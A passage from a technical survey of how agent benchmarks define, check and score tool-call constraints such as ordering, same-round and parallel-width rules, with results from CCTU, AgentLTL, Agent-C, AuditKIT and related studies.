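In round 3 of the trip example, the model issued `verify_user` and `book_trip` together, in that order. It called each tool once, so the trace gets the same verdict under all four definitions. That verdict depends on whether "before" refers to list position or to rounds.

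| Meaning of "before" | `verify_user` | `book_trip` | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in the list of calls | Position 3 | Position 4 | Obeyed |
| In an earlier round | Round 3 | Round 3 | Broken |

Positions count from 0, as in AgentLTL.

The second meaning is much safer for an authorization rule, because the model wrote the booking request before it had the verification result. The verification succeeded in this run, but if it had failed, the agent might have booked a trip for an unverified customer, and the trace would still have passed a check on list position. List position protects against this only if the application runs the calls in the listed order and stops at the first failure. The LangGraph thread recommends that developers disallow parallel calls to a tool that needs prior authorization.

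Elkoussy and Perez leave unclear which meaning their program applies. Their formal definitions order calls by position alone. Their published output also compares positions in one flat list, but the agent in that run made one call per step, so both meanings would give the same result. When discussing the results, however, they refer to "step-boundary ordering", which suggests that a call counts as earlier only if it belongs to an earlier step. They also attribute many ordering failures to models batching calls that should be sequential. This fits either meaning, because batching can change the order of the list, as it does in a, a, b, b, b, b.

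The CCTU paper does not settle the question either. Ye and colleagues print the code that checks per-tool limits but omit `ToolOrderHandler`, which checks order. They describe the rules as requiring "a strict temporal order", which fits both meanings. If `ToolOrderHandler` goes through the calls in a round one at a time, as the handler for limits does, it will have recorded `verify_user` by the time it reaches `book_trip` and will accept both. If it compares each call only with earlier rounds, it will reject `book_trip`.

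A benchmark could remove the ambiguity and make clear what the model should do by stating the rule as "receive the result of `verify_user` before calling `book_trip`".

### Conditions on the earlier call

A list of tool names can't express everything a developer means by "verify the customer first". An agent could call the tools in the right order and still book after `verify_user` returns an error, or book for a different customer than the one it verified.

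Agent-C, the system that Kamath and colleagues developed, has a rule language that can deal with these cases. Its `Before` rule has four parts: the later call, a condition that determines when the rule applies, the earlier call, and a condition that the earlier call must meet. For the trip example, a developer could write:

`Before(book_trip(customer=c1), True, f:verify_user(customer=c2), output(f) == "verified" && c1 == c2)`

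Here `True` means that the rule applies to every booking, and `f` labels the earlier call so that the last part can refer to its output. The rule allows a booking only if the agent has already successfully verified the same customer.

Kamath and colleagues' rule for the τ-bench shop works in the same way. Before the agent calls `get_order_details`, it must have called `find_user_id_by_email`, and three further conditions must hold:

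- The email lookup found a customer.
- The order exists.
- The order belongs to the customer that the lookup found.

The order's owner might not appear in the agent's earlier calls. Agent-C therefore lets tool developers supply functions that read the shop's records without changing them. It saves what these functions return along with each call's name, arguments and output, so its trace contains more than AgentLTL's.

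One successful lookup covers any number of later requests about the same customer's orders. If the agent then opens another customer's order, the rule blocks the call, whereas CCTU's list format can't distinguish one customer's order from another's. The shop's policy also lets customers identify themselves by name and postcode instead of email, but the published rule mentions only the email lookup, so on its own it would block an agent that had correctly used the other method. The rule also can't establish that the person in the chat is the customer, only that they supplied the customer's email address.

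The condition on the output also largely rules out issuing both calls in the same round, because `verify_user` would have no output yet when Agent-C checks the proposed `book_trip`. Kamath and colleagues model an agent that makes one call, receives the result and then generates the next.

Agent-C and AgentLTL both have rules named `Before` and `After`, but they mean different things.

| Name | In AgentLTL | In Agent-C |
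|---|---|---|
| `Before` | The agent calls both tools, and the first call to one precedes the first call to the other | The agent may make the later call only if it has already made a suitable earlier one |
| `After` | The same as `Before`, with the tools swapped | Once the agent has made the first call, it must make a suitable second call at some point |

The order of the arguments differs too. AgentLTL's `Before` lists the earlier tool first and Agent-C's lists the later one first, so a developer who copied a rule from one language to the other could reverse the required order.

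In Kamath and colleagues' example of `After`, an agent that opens a file must later close it. A program can't detect a violation until the run ends, because the agent might still close the file. Agent-C also has `Seq`, which requires the trace to contain one call followed by another, such as using a particular resource and later disposing of it. An agent that never used the resource would fail this rule but pass an equivalent `Before` or `After` rule.

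### Why order is hard to follow

In Elkoussy and Perez's tests, all seven models did worst on rules about the full sequence of calls, partly because such a rule has to hold across the whole procedure. The correct traces in their benchmark have between 2 and 50 calls, and a trace with one missing call fails `InOrder`. If an agent has an independent 2% chance of omitting each call, it will include every call in about 90% of 5-call sequences but only about 36% of 50-call sequences.

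Models may also skip steps that seem unnecessary. In CCTU's monument case, the agent must call `philosopher_concept_identifier` before `historical_figure_info`. Most models can identify the philosopher with the famous allegory as Plato without the first tool, so they could look up his birthplace directly. The instructions require the agent to treat its own knowledge as unverified and get every fact from a tool, but skipping the first call would usually still produce the right answer.

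General advice in the prompt can encourage the wrong order too. In the same case, CCTU instructs the agent to do tasks in sequence if one needs another's output, and otherwise to group them into one round. This saves time, but a policy may require an order between calls that don't share data. If `book_trip` doesn't need anything from `verify_user`, then under this advice the agent should call them together. As with call limits, the model has to treat the rule as an exception to the advice.

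Elkoussy and Perez suggest that batching and skipping both happen because models rely on what they remember from training when following the procedure becomes laborious. They support this with a separate experiment, in which three models had to find where functions and classes were defined in 16 Python projects. If the models were relying on memory, they should have done better on popular projects, which appear more often in training data. Accuracy ranged from 24.0% to 52.0% depending on popularity, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction. The main text gives the higher figure for popular projects, while the appendix gives it for obscure ones. Popular projects also tend to be larger and harder to search, as Elkoussy and Perez acknowledge, so even a clear trend wouldn't show whether memory was responsible.

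## Calls that must be made in the same round

The trip agent's third rule was to call `search_flights` and `search_hotels` together. Researchers describe rules like this as "parallel", but they use the same word for other things, so three ideas need separating:

- A same-round constraint names particular tools and requires the agent to call them in one round.
- A parallel width limit sets how many calls, or how many different tools, a round may or must contain, whichever tools they are.
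- An agent may also make parallel calls simply to save time, without any rule that requires it.

An agent that makes five searches in every round may be very efficient, but it exceeds a maximum width of three. It also breaks the trip rule unless the five calls include both named tools.

### How CCTU writes these rules

Ye and colleagues call a same-round constraint a "parallel dependency". Their example is an agent that has to log data while updating it. CCTU stores the rule as a group of tool names, so the trip rule would look like this:

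`{"parallel_groups": [["search_flights", "search_hotels"]]}`

A group can contain more than two tools, and a test case can have several groups. If a call breaks the rule, CCTU rejects it and returns an explanation.

A width limit needs two numbers and a unit:

`{"min_parallelCallTypes": 2, "max_parallelCallTypes": 3, "unit": "type"}`

CCTU counts the different tools used in a round if the unit is "type", and the total number of calls if it is "num". Three weather lookups for three cities have a width of 1 by type and 3 by number. The default is "type", so if a rule doesn't specify the unit, an agent could make twenty calls to one tool in a single round without exceeding a maximum of 1.

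The minimum and maximum also apply to different numbers of rounds. If w_r is the width of round r:

- Maximum *M*: w_r ≤ *M* for every round
- Minimum *m*: w_r ≥ *m* for at least one round

When the limits on tools called together are a minimum of 2 and a maximum of 3, the agent has to reach the minimum in only one round. It could call one tool at a time for ten rounds, call two together once, and obey both limits. Applying the minimum to every round would be much stricter, because the agent could never call just one tool in a round, even when its next step depended on that result.

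In the trip example, the three rounds with calls have widths of 1, 2 and 2 under either unit. The run meets a minimum of 2 and stays within a maximum of 2, but two of its rounds would exceed a maximum of 1.

CCTU ignores calls above the maximum and doesn't let the agent finish until it has met the minimum. An agent that has already found everything it needs by making one call at a time must add a round with enough simultaneous calls before it can answer. The extra calls may be useless, but they still count towards any call limits. If the unit is "num", the agent can meet the minimum by repeating a call it has already made, which doesn't show that it can divide a task into independent parts.

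### Two meanings of "together"

"Call A and B together" could mean that at least one round contains both tools:

there is a round r in which the agent calls A and B

It could also mean that neither tool may ever appear without the other:

for every round r, the agent calls A in r if and only if it calls B in r

These rules differ much as the two main meanings of "before" do. An agent that never uses either tool fails the looser rule, which requires it to make the calls at some point, but passes the stricter one, which only restricts how it makes them.

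Neither quite fits the logging example, where the requirement applies in only one direction. Every update needs a log entry, but the agent may have good reasons to log something when it isn't updating data. The table includes this one-way rule and uses a plus sign to join calls in the same round.

| Rule | A+B | A, then A+B | A+B, then B | A, then B | Neither tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one round has both | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
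| A and B always appear together | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Every round with A also has B | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass |

The first two rules give opposite verdicts on the trip run.

| Meaning of "together" | Deciding round | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| At least one round has both | Round 2 has both | Obeyed |
| Always in the same round | Round 1 has only `search_flights` | Broken |

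The stricter meaning also makes errors harder to recover from. If the agent makes both searches in round 1 and only the flight search fails, it can't retry the flight search alone. It must also repeat the hotel search, which already worked. If `search_hotels` has a limit of one call, the agent can't retry the flight search at all.

A program needs to know the round of each call, as well as its position, to check any of these rules. The list "`search_flights`, `search_flights`, `search_hotels`" could come from the trip run, where the agent called both tools in one round, or from a run where an agent made the three calls in three rounds.

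### The "one of" message in CCTU

CCTU's format doesn't specify which meaning its checking program uses, but a published error message gives some evidence. The message comes from a case in which the agent must compare the number of species in a forest with the weight of a satellite. The agent first has to find a biologist's paper to identify the forest, and work out which country is known for innovation in electronics to identify the satellite. These two first steps are independent, and the rule requires the agent to take them in the same round.

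When a model called `academic_paper_finder` by itself, CCTU rejected the call with the message that the tool "should be called in parallel with one of [academic_paper_finder, innovation_country_identifier]".

Taken literally, this doesn't explain the rejection, because the list includes the tool that the model had just called. The program evidently requires both listed tools in the same round, since it rejected the lone call and then accepted a round with both. It also rejected a round that paired `academic_paper_finder` with `satellite_info_retriever`, which isn't on the list.

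Immediate rejection of a lone call suggests the stricter meaning. If the rule required only one round with both tools, the program would not need to reject that call, because the agent could still call both together later. But the example doesn't show whether the agent may call either tool by itself after it has called both together once.

"One of" also leaves it unclear what larger groups require. The instructions for creating the rules say that the agent must call every tool in a group simultaneously, while the message implies that one companion is enough. These requirements differ once a group has three tools, because a round that contains A and B but not C would meet only the second. It is also unclear whether two calls to `academic_paper_finder` in one round would pass. The paper omits the code for `ToolParallelHandler`, which would settle these points.

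The wording of the message matters during the run as well as in scoring, because the model uses it to correct its mistake. Seed-2.0-Pro, for example, called the tool by itself again after receiving the message. "Call `academic_paper_finder` and `innovation_country_identifier` in the same round" would be shorter and clearer.

### Why same-round rules are hard to obey

To choose parallel calls without a rule, a model has to work out which parts of the task are independent. In the forest and satellite case, it must recognize that the question contains two chains whose first steps can share a round, while the steps within each chain must happen in sequence. A same-round constraint removes some of this work by naming the tools, but the model still has to find the point at which it can call them all.

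An agent must have every argument ready before it makes calls in the same round, because those calls can't use each other's results. For the same reason, a same-round constraint can conflict with an ordering constraint.

Sometimes the arguments become available at different times. Suppose the trip agent knows the travel dates from the start but has to look up the customer's hotel budget. It could search for flights immediately, which would follow the usual advice to do independent work as early as possible. Under the stricter meaning of "together", it has to delay that search until it knows the budget, so the model must plan at least one round ahead.

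As with call limits, models may follow the rule less reliably as the conversation grows. Salesforce researchers had this problem in *W&D* when they wanted research agents to make a certain number of calls per round. They tried either stating the number once in the initial instructions or repeating it in a message before every output. Repeating it made the agents more consistent, and their average number of calls was then very close to the number requested. CCTU's agents normally get no such reminders, which makes their task harder.

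### Measuring parallel calls without a rule

A benchmark can test for parallel calls even if its instructions contain no rule about them. The best-known example is the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which tests whether models make the right tool calls. In its `parallel` category, the correct response is several independent calls. In `parallel_multiple`, the model must also choose the right tools from several.

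These categories score a single model output, so in effect they require the model to make all the calls in the same round. A model that would have made some of the calls in the next round cannot do so. A response with three of four required calls fails, just like a response with none.

In *A Unified Evaluation Spine for LLMs and Agentic Systems*, Arora, Avaiya and colleagues (2026) describe AuditKIT, a software library with more detailed measures. They reviewed the scoring code of eight evaluation tools, including BFCL, and found that all of them combine the calls from all rounds into one list, so none could distinguish two runs that made the same calls in different rounds.

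AuditKIT compares a run with a reference trajectory that the evaluator has divided into rounds. It first pairs the agent's calls with the reference calls, by default requiring the same tool and arguments. It then calculates three scores:

- Parallel recall is the share of reference groups of two or more calls that the agent made in full in one round.
- Parallel precision looks at rounds in which the agent made two or more calls that match the reference. It is the share of those rounds whose matching calls all come from the same reference round.
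- Detection is 1 if the agent and the reference both have a round with several calls, or if neither does. Otherwise it is 0.

Low recall means the agent made independent calls one at a time, and low precision means it batched calls that the reference separates, usually because one needs the other's result.

Arora and colleagues use the request "Which is warmer, Paris or Rome? Book AZ-61 if it's Rome." The reference has both weather lookups in round 1 and the booking in round 2. The table applies their formulas to four runs, each with the same three calls.

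| Run | Recall | Precision | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris+Rome, then booking | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Paris, then Rome, then booking | 0 | No score | 0 |
| Paris+Rome+booking | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Paris, then Rome+booking | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A measure that only compares the calls would give all four runs full marks. The second run is slower than necessary, but the agent still knows both temperatures before it books. In the last two runs, the agent books the flight before it can know which city is warmer. The last run gets the grouping entirely wrong but still scores 1 for detection, because detection only measures whether the agent made any parallel calls. The second run has no precision score because it has no round with several calls, and AuditKIT leaves out a score when there is nothing to measure.

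The trip run can be scored the same way against a reference that has both searches first, then `verify_user`, then `book_trip`. Recall is 1, because round 2 contains both searches. Precision is 0.5, because the calls in round 2 belong together but those in round 3 don't. The failed search in round 1 has a different date, so it matches nothing in the reference and affects neither score.

The result depends on which reference the evaluator chooses. For example, a tool that compared the weather in two cities could replace both lookups with one call. AuditKIT lets evaluators list several acceptable routes and scores the run against the one that fits best, which makes the scores somewhat generous. Arora and colleagues also stress that these measures don't establish whether the agent completed the task.

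They tried the measures on 100 questions from each BFCL category with two older open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. Both made the complete group of calls on 89% of the `parallel` questions, and on 83% and 84% of the `parallel_multiple` questions. Doubling the model's size made almost no difference. When extra calls also counted as failures, the `parallel_multiple` figures fell to 80% and 81%.

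Precision was necessarily 1.00 throughout. Every BFCL reference in the test has only one round, so there are no dependent calls for a model to batch by mistake. BFCL's parallel categories can therefore show that a model fails to make independent calls together, but not that it recognizes when calls should be made in separate rounds.

### What parallel calls save

The main saving comes from having fewer rounds, because the model normally processes the whole conversation again in each one. Suppose an agent makes *N* calls, *w* in each round, and each call adds *L* tokens to the conversation. Leaving aside the original prompt, the model processes this many input tokens by the time it answers:

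*L* × *N* × (*N*/*w* + 1) / 2

If an agent makes 60 calls of 1,000 tokens each, and the model processes all the accumulated call tokens after each round, it processes a total of 1.83 million tokens at one call per round, 930,000 at two and 390,000 at five.

*E-Bench* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2026) found differences of about this size between models. Its 323 tasks are set in simulated versions of a game, a music service and a meeting service. The agent must make changes, such as deleting certain friends or booking a meeting room, and a program checks the resulting database. No rule requires parallel calls, but many tasks involve looking up several songs or several people's schedules.

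Seed-2.1-Pro made 1.80 calls per round and used 1.25 million tokens per task, and Grok-4.5 made 2.06 and used 1.12 million. Models that made at least four calls per round averaged 0.44 million tokens per task. The difference didn't come from making fewer calls. On a subset of 265 tasks, Grok-4.5 made 59 calls in 30 rounds, while GPT-5.5 made 60 calls in fewer than 13.

This is a comparison between models rather than an experiment, and the models also differ in how much they write. More tokens don't necessarily mean a higher bill. Grok-4.5 cost $0.50 per task and GPT-5.5 cost $1.79, because their prices per token are so different. Models that made more calls per round weren't necessarily more accurate. GLM-5.2 made the most calls per round on the same subset, at 5.7, and succeeded in 53% of attempts, compared with 65% for Grok-4.5.

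The number of calls per round is a poor measure if the agent can write programs that call tools. When Zheng and colleagues allowed this, models' direct calls fell from an average of 60.4 to 15.9 per task, and rounds fell from 14.9 to 9.9. Direct calls per round dropped from about 4.1 to 1.6, but a single call could run a program that looked up dozens of songs. A limit on calls per round that counted only direct calls would not cover those lookups.

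### When wider rounds improve the answer

*W&D* provides better evidence about cause and effect because it varied the number of calls per round for the same model. Before each output, the agent was told to make either *m* or *m* + 1 calls if it needed to call tools. This is a width limit, but unlike CCTU's, its minimum applies to every round with calls.

The table shows the accuracy of GPT-5 on 100 BrowseComp questions. The agent had to answer when it reached the limit on rounds.

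| Calls per round | Limit of 10 rounds | Limit of 25 | Limit of 100 | Average rounds used, limit of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 55% | 66% | 45.7 |
| 3 | 48% | 68% | 68% | 23.8 |
| 5 | 53% | 65% | 60% | 19.9 |
| 8 | 56% | 67% | 63% | 15.2 |

More calls per round helped most when the agent had few rounds. With a limit of 10 rounds, accuracy rose steadily from 44% to 56% as the number of calls per round increased. With a limit of 100, the agent had enough rounds to make its searches one by one, and accuracy was slightly lower with five or eight calls per round than with one. There were only 100 questions, so a difference of a few points could easily be chance.

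The savings in money and time were clearer. With a limit of 100 rounds, making three calls per round cost $65.70 for the 100 questions and took an average of 904 seconds per question, compared with $102.50 and 1,523 seconds for one call per round. But the agent making three calls per round made more calls in total, roughly 70 per question instead of 45, so it would do badly under a tight limit on calls even though it would do well under a tight limit on rounds.

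The researchers read through runs to find out why accuracy could improve. One reason was that several searches gave the agent more sources to compare. When asked about women's share of parliamentary seats in Northern Africa in 2021, the agent with single calls took 22.25% from a database, while the agent with parallel calls found the correct figure, 24.3%, in the United Nations' statistical yearbook. Several simple searches also worked better than one search that contained every detail of the question.

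Repeated calls could also expose a faulty tool. In a question about tuition fees at Virginia Tech, the page-reading tool failed to extract any text from a document, and the model that summarized its output made up an answer. The agent with single calls accepted that answer, while the agent with parallel calls tried several extractions, got several different made-up answers, and concluded that something was wrong. A benchmark that penalizes redundant calls would have penalized the repeated extractions that exposed this error.

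The benefits were smaller for the two open models. DeepSeek-V3.2 improved from 38% to 39% and needed fewer rounds. Qwen3-235B improved from 8% to 11%, but its average number of rounds rose from 18.5 to 52.1.

The best number of calls per round may also change during a run. An agent that made three calls per round for the first 25 rounds, then two, then one, reached 74%. The reverse order reached 63%, and letting the model choose between one and four calls reached 72%. Reducing the number over time makes sense for research, where an agent can search broadly at first and then follow up on what it finds. The same caution about 100 questions applies here.

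Almost all the calls in this experiment were searches and page reads, which rarely depend on each other and don't change anything. So we can conclude little from the results about tasks in which a call made too early uses the wrong input or has side effects.

### When agents batch dependent calls

*TPS-Bench* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests tasks with more dependencies. Its 200 tasks combine jobs such as checking a calendar, searching the web and planning a route, with 141 tools available. Agents are prompted to identify dependencies and run independent sub-tasks in parallel. A language model estimates the share of sub-tasks the agent completed, and its scores correlated well with human scores (0.84).

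These are the results on the harder set, in which sub-tasks often depend on one another:

| Model | Sub-tasks completed | Rounds with calls | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 64.7% | 35.0 | 218 s |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 62.0% | 6.0 | 343 s |
| Qwen3-32B | 56.7% | 3.1 | 226 s |
| Kimi-K2 | 52.3% | 19.7 | 217 s |
| GPT-4o | 45.1% | 2.5 | 77 s |
| QwQ-32B | 29.4% | 1.05 | 171 s |

QwQ-32B usually made all its calls in one round, even when some of them needed the results of others, and it completed the fewest sub-tasks. But using more rounds didn't guarantee a better result. Kimi-K2 used six times as many rounds as Qwen3-32B and completed less.

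For four of the models, Xu and colleagues then compared each model's performance with parallel and sequential calls. Sequential calls generally took more time and tokens but improved completion somewhat. GLM-4.5's completion rate rose from 63.1% to 71.8%, a surprisingly large gain for a model that already worked mostly in sequence. DeepSeek-R1's time rose from 362 to 424 seconds. Xu and colleagues think the extra rounds give the model more chances to notice dependencies.

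Training a very small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on 100 tasks with a reward for both completion and parallel calls raised completion from 26.8% to 33.1% and cut time from 42 to 36 seconds. The model also became much better at selecting tools, so better scheduling may explain only part of the improvement.

Another approach is to make the agent write down the dependencies between calls before it makes any. *ParaAgent* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model with 4 billion parameters to list the calls it intends to make and the pairs in which one call needs another's output or effect. The model then makes every call that has no unfinished prerequisites, waits for the results, and repeats with the remaining calls. In the trip example, both searches and `verify_user` could go in the first round, and `book_trip` would have to wait.

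Yue and colleagues tested the agent on 765 tasks from ToolBench, a collection of web-service tasks. The tasks also required finding suitable tools, and another model simulated the tools' responses. The table shows average success, with two attempts allowed per task.

| Model | One call at a time | Tree search | Parallel calls | ParaAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 30.9% | 47.7% | 29.3% | 59.9% |
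| Qwen3-32B | 41.0% | 45.8% | 31.6% | Not tested |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.0% | 52.3% | 55.5% | Not tested |

Tree search lets an agent go back after a failure and try a different approach. ParaAgent, built on Qwen3-4B, did better than all the alternatives, including those that used much larger models. Its advantage came from tasks that needed several tools, but GPT-4.1 did better on tasks with a single tool.

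ParaAgent made about two calls or tool searches per round, while none of the other agents averaged more than 1.1. The "parallel" agents therefore hardly used parallel calls, so the other columns don't show that unplanned parallel calls harm weaker models. ParaAgent also had extensive training that the ordinary Qwen and GPT models lacked, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of planning.

Yue and colleagues isolated it better by removing the part of the training reward that compared the agent's plan with a map of dependencies between 50,011 tools. Several language models had produced this map by voting on pairs of tools. Without that part of the reward, success on a single attempt fell from 49.7% to 44.6% on ToolBench and from 24% to 18% on API-Bank, a smaller set of 50 tasks. The average number of rounds also fell, from 3.76 to 3.52. Yue and colleagues suggest that the agent began making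 dependent calls before their inputs were ready, which saved rounds but caused more tasks to fail.

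## Building a test case whose constraints can all be met

Rules that are each reasonable can be impossible to follow together. Suppose the trip agent's hotel search needs an arrival time that only the flight search can provide. The agent may call `search_flights` at most once, and at least one round must contain both searches. It could meet any two of these three requirements:

- If it could search for flights twice, it could do so once alone and then again alongside the hotel search.
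- If the hotel search didn't need the arrival time, one round with both searches would be enough.
- If the searches didn't have to go together, it could make one after the other.

If no run can meet all of a test case's constraints, every agent will fail the case, and in the results this failure looks just like one caused by a weak model. Whoever writes a test case therefore has to make sure that at least one run solves the task and follows every rule.

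### Testing whether the rules fit together

The author first needs a list of calls that would solve the task, and has to know which calls must wait for others. Let *N* be the number of calls, *W* the most calls that fit in one round, and *L* the length of the longest chain in which each call must wait for the one before. A run is possible only if:

- each tool's limit is at least the number of calls the task needs from that tool, and any limit on total calls is at least *N*
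- the number of rounds with tool calls is at least *L*, because each call in the chain needs its own round
- the number of rounds with tool calls is also at least *N*/*W*, rounded up
- one more round is available for the final answer.

The last three conditions combine into a minimum for the limit on rounds, *R*:

*R* ≥ max(*L*, ⌈*N*/*W*⌉) + 1

Suppose a task needs six calls. Tools A, B and C form a chain, and the other three calls all go to tool D and depend on nothing. At most two calls fit in a round. Then *L* is 3 and *N*/*W* is also 3, so the agent needs at least four rounds, and four are enough:

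| Round | Model output |
|---|---|
| 1 | A and D |
| 2 | B and D |
| 3 | C and D |
| 4 | Final answer |

This schedule has no slack, because any failed call would force the agent into a fifth round.

Small changes to the rules can make the task impossible or require more rounds.

| New rule | Effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| At most three rounds | Impossible | Only two rounds are left for tools, and the chain needs three |
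| At most two calls to D | Impossible | The task needs three |
| A and B always in the same round | Impossible | B needs a result from A in an earlier round |
| At most one call per round | Needs seven rounds | Six calls, then the answer |
| C in an earlier round than any D | Needs six rounds | A, B and C each take a round alone, and the three D calls then take two |

Whether the constraints on A and B contradict each other depends on what "together" means. If only one round has to contain both tools, the agent can call A in round 1 and call A again with B in round 2. That makes seven calls, which take four rounds at two per round, so the agent needs five rounds in total. A limit of one call to A would also rule this out.

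The last row of the table shows that the formula can prove a task impossible but not possible. The longest chain is now A, B, C, D, so the formula gives a minimum of five rounds, but the agent needs six. To prove that a task is possible, the author has to find a schedule that works. This is the same problem as assigning jobs with prerequisites to a fixed number of machines. Edward Coffman and Ronald Graham published a method in 1972 that always finds the shortest schedule when two jobs can run at once. With more than two, its schedule may be longer than the shortest one, but never more than twice as long. Most test cases have few enough calls that a program could try every arrangement.

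Other kinds of rule need their own checks. Ordering rules must not form a loop, either with each other or with the order the data require. A minimum number of rounds can conflict with a maximum number of calls, because an agent that answers only once needs at least two calls to fill three rounds. If a width limit counts different tools instead of calls, all three D calls can go in one round with A, so the condition on *N*/*W* no longer applies.

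These checks also work on published cases. In CCTU's case about the monument and the telephone, the agent needs eight results from seven tools. Seven of the results form a chain, and the agent can look up the telephone's date in the same round as any of the others, so it needs eight rounds including the answer. The case allows 20 rounds, which is generous, but only one call to `philosopher_concept_identifier`, which is exactly what the task requires.

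All of this assumes that the author knows which calls the task needs, which is easy to misjudge. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) describes a benchmark of deliberately impossible tasks, in which the right response is to stop. Its developers made each task impossible by identifying the tools critical to it and removing them. People checked a sample of 283 tasks and confirmed that just over 94% were impossible. In the rest, an agent may have had another way to reach the answer.

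### How CCTU adds rules to existing tasks

CCTU starts from tasks that already have a solution. Ye, Jiang and colleagues introduced FTRL, a method for training models to use tools, with a test set of 200 tasks, in *Feedback-Driven Tool-Use Improvements in Large Language Models via Automated Build Environments* (2025). They split each question into sub-questions and designed a tool to answer each one. They then merged overlapping tools, made the tools more complex, and added others the task doesn't need. Each tool is a Python function that returns the known answer when it receives the right arguments.

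Merging the tools affects call limits because one tool may now have to answer two sub-questions. The number of calls a task needs therefore depends on how many sub-questions it has, not how many tools.

FTRL has 50 test tasks in each of four structures. The structure determines which rules about the pattern of calls CCTU may add.

| Structure | Sub-questions | Ordering rules | Same-round rules and width limits |
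|---|---|---|---|
| Single-hop | One | No | No |
| Parallel single-hop | Several, all independent | No | Yes |
| Multi-hop | A chain, each needing the previous answer | Yes | No |
| Parallel multi-hop | Some independent, some in chains | Yes | Yes |

Ye and colleagues then turned each task into a CCTU case in six steps. They used Qwen3-32B in the first five because it performs well at low cost.

1. **Record a correct run.** The model works on the task until it has answered every sub-question. To make this easier, it sees the unsolved sub-questions and the code of the tools. The resulting reference trajectory keeps the model's failed attempts, because Ye and colleagues wanted more variety in the rules.
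2. **Add rules.** The three toolset constraints are already in the tool descriptions. The pipeline goes through the other nine types, skips any that the structure excludes, and adds each of the rest with a probability of 0.5. The model writes the rule itself. Its instructions are to allow the reference trajectory without treating it as the only correct answer.
3. **Look for conflicts.** The model checks the rules against each other, against the structure of the task and against the tools. If it finds a conflict, it revises the rules and checks again.
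4. **Write the prompt.** The model invents some background for the task and places each rule somewhere in a long set of standing instructions.
5. **Write the checks.** The model produces the settings or code that will test each rule.
6. **Review by people.** Computer science graduate students correct the case and its code.

With these probabilities, the average case should have 6.75 types of constraint, including the three toolset types. That is close to the reported average of seven. But independent draws would leave about 25 of the 200 cases without any resource constraint, and every case has at least one. The pipeline probably redraws the rules when that happens, which would raise the expected average to 6.96.

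The conflict check in step 3 has two weaknesses: the model checks its own work, and it isn't given the reference trajectory. A more reliable test, which the published pipeline lacks, would be to run the reference trajectory through the finished checks, leaving out any malformed calls. If the trajectory passes, the case is possible. If it fails, either a rule or a check needs review.

Step 4 can also introduce conflicts after the check. The model is instructed to delete any general advice that conflicts with a specific rule, but in the monument case it kept the advice to retry alongside the limit of one call.

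### What the reviewers corrected

Six students reviewed the cases independently over three weeks. A student would check a case, revise it if necessary and pass it on, until two students in a row found nothing wrong. They reviewed the code in the same way.

| What they reviewed | Corrected in one round | Corrected in two rounds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data (the task and its rules) | 38 | 6 | 44 |
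| Validation code | 19 | 35 | 54 |

Ye and colleagues report revision rates of 21% for data and 27% for code, although 44 data revisions out of 200 cases is 22%. Their statement that more than 70% of cases needed no correction is true of each review separately. Between 54 and 98 cases needed at least one correction, depending on how many needed both kinds. Most of the faulty data took one round to fix, while most of the faulty code took two. Ye and colleagues attribute the higher rate for code to Qwen3-32B not being a specialized coding model.

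One of the corrected cases asks for the total wattage of two kitchen appliances, a GE cooktop and a Bosch range. The agent has to look up each appliance separately with the same tool, but the model had set a limit of one call in total. The reviewers raised the limit to two, which made the case possible but left no room for a failed call.

In another case, the agent must find out who won Egypt's 2023 presidential election. A single lookup is enough, so a good agent needs two rounds. The model had set a minimum of three, apparently because the reference trajectory contained failed attempts. An agent could have met this minimum by making a pointless second call, but the rule would have penalized the most efficient solution. The reviewers changed the minimum of three rounds to a maximum of three.

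Some rules about the answer also conflicted with each other. In one case, the whole answer had to be a JSON object, which ends with a curly bracket, but it also had to end with a full stop. The reviewers changed the first rule so that the answer only had to include a JSON object.

The printed instructions for the conflict check give all three problems as examples of what to look for. Either the model missed them despite the warning, or Ye and colleagues added the examples after the reviewers found the mistakes.

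Faulty checking code can make a test case unfair even when its rules are fine. One rule required Markdown formatting, such as headings, lists or bold type. The generated code rejected any answer that didn't include all three of a heading, a list and emphasized text, so the reviewers changed it to require only one. In another case, code meant to check for valid JSON also checked the word count, so an agent could have lost credit twice for one mistake.

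### How AgentLTL derives rules from a correct run

Elkoussy and Perez avoid most of these problems by first having a program carry out a procedure correctly, then deriving the rules from the record of what it did.

Elkoussy and Perez's benchmark has 12 templates, each of which is a pattern of steps such as a loop or a branch. Two are simple sequences, three apply the same steps to every item in a list, one has loops inside loops, one has several branches, and five combine these patterns. They modelled the templates on common jobs for agents, such as fetching results page by page or validating records one at a time. The tools do fixed arithmetic and have names like `tool_a`, so an agent can't guess the procedure from the tool names.

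A template, a difficulty level from 1 to 5 and a number called a seed determine everything about a task, including the prompt, the correct trace, the answer and the rules. A higher level makes the task longer but never changes the procedure. In one template, the agent calls `tool_a` with 1, then 2, and so on. It adds each even result to a total, adds double each odd result, and stops when the total reaches a target. At level 1 the target is 10. The first call returns 2 and the second returns 5, so the total is 2 + 10 = 12 and the agent stops after two calls. At level 2 the target is 25, and the agent needs five calls to reach it.

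The program then derives six kinds of rule from the correct trace. The table shows rules of each kind for the earlier task, in which the agent gets a list of three even numbers, processes each one and adds up the results.

| Kind of rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Branching | Call `tool_b` and not `tool_c` |
| Arguments given in the prompt | Call `tool_a` with seed 42 |
| Full sequence | `tool_a`, then `tool_b` three times, then `tool_d` |
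| Order of particular calls | First `tool_b` before first `tool_d` |
| Number of calls | Exactly three to `tool_b` |
| Exact arguments | Call `tool_d` with 11, 11 and 11 |

Every rule describes the same correct trace, so that trace satisfies all of them and nobody has to search for conflicts, provided the program that derives the rules has no bugs.

The trace then only has to fit within the agent's overall call budget, which is 10 times the level plus 10. Some loops at level 5 would take more than 200 calls, far above the budget of 60, so Elkoussy and Perez removed every task that needs more than 50.

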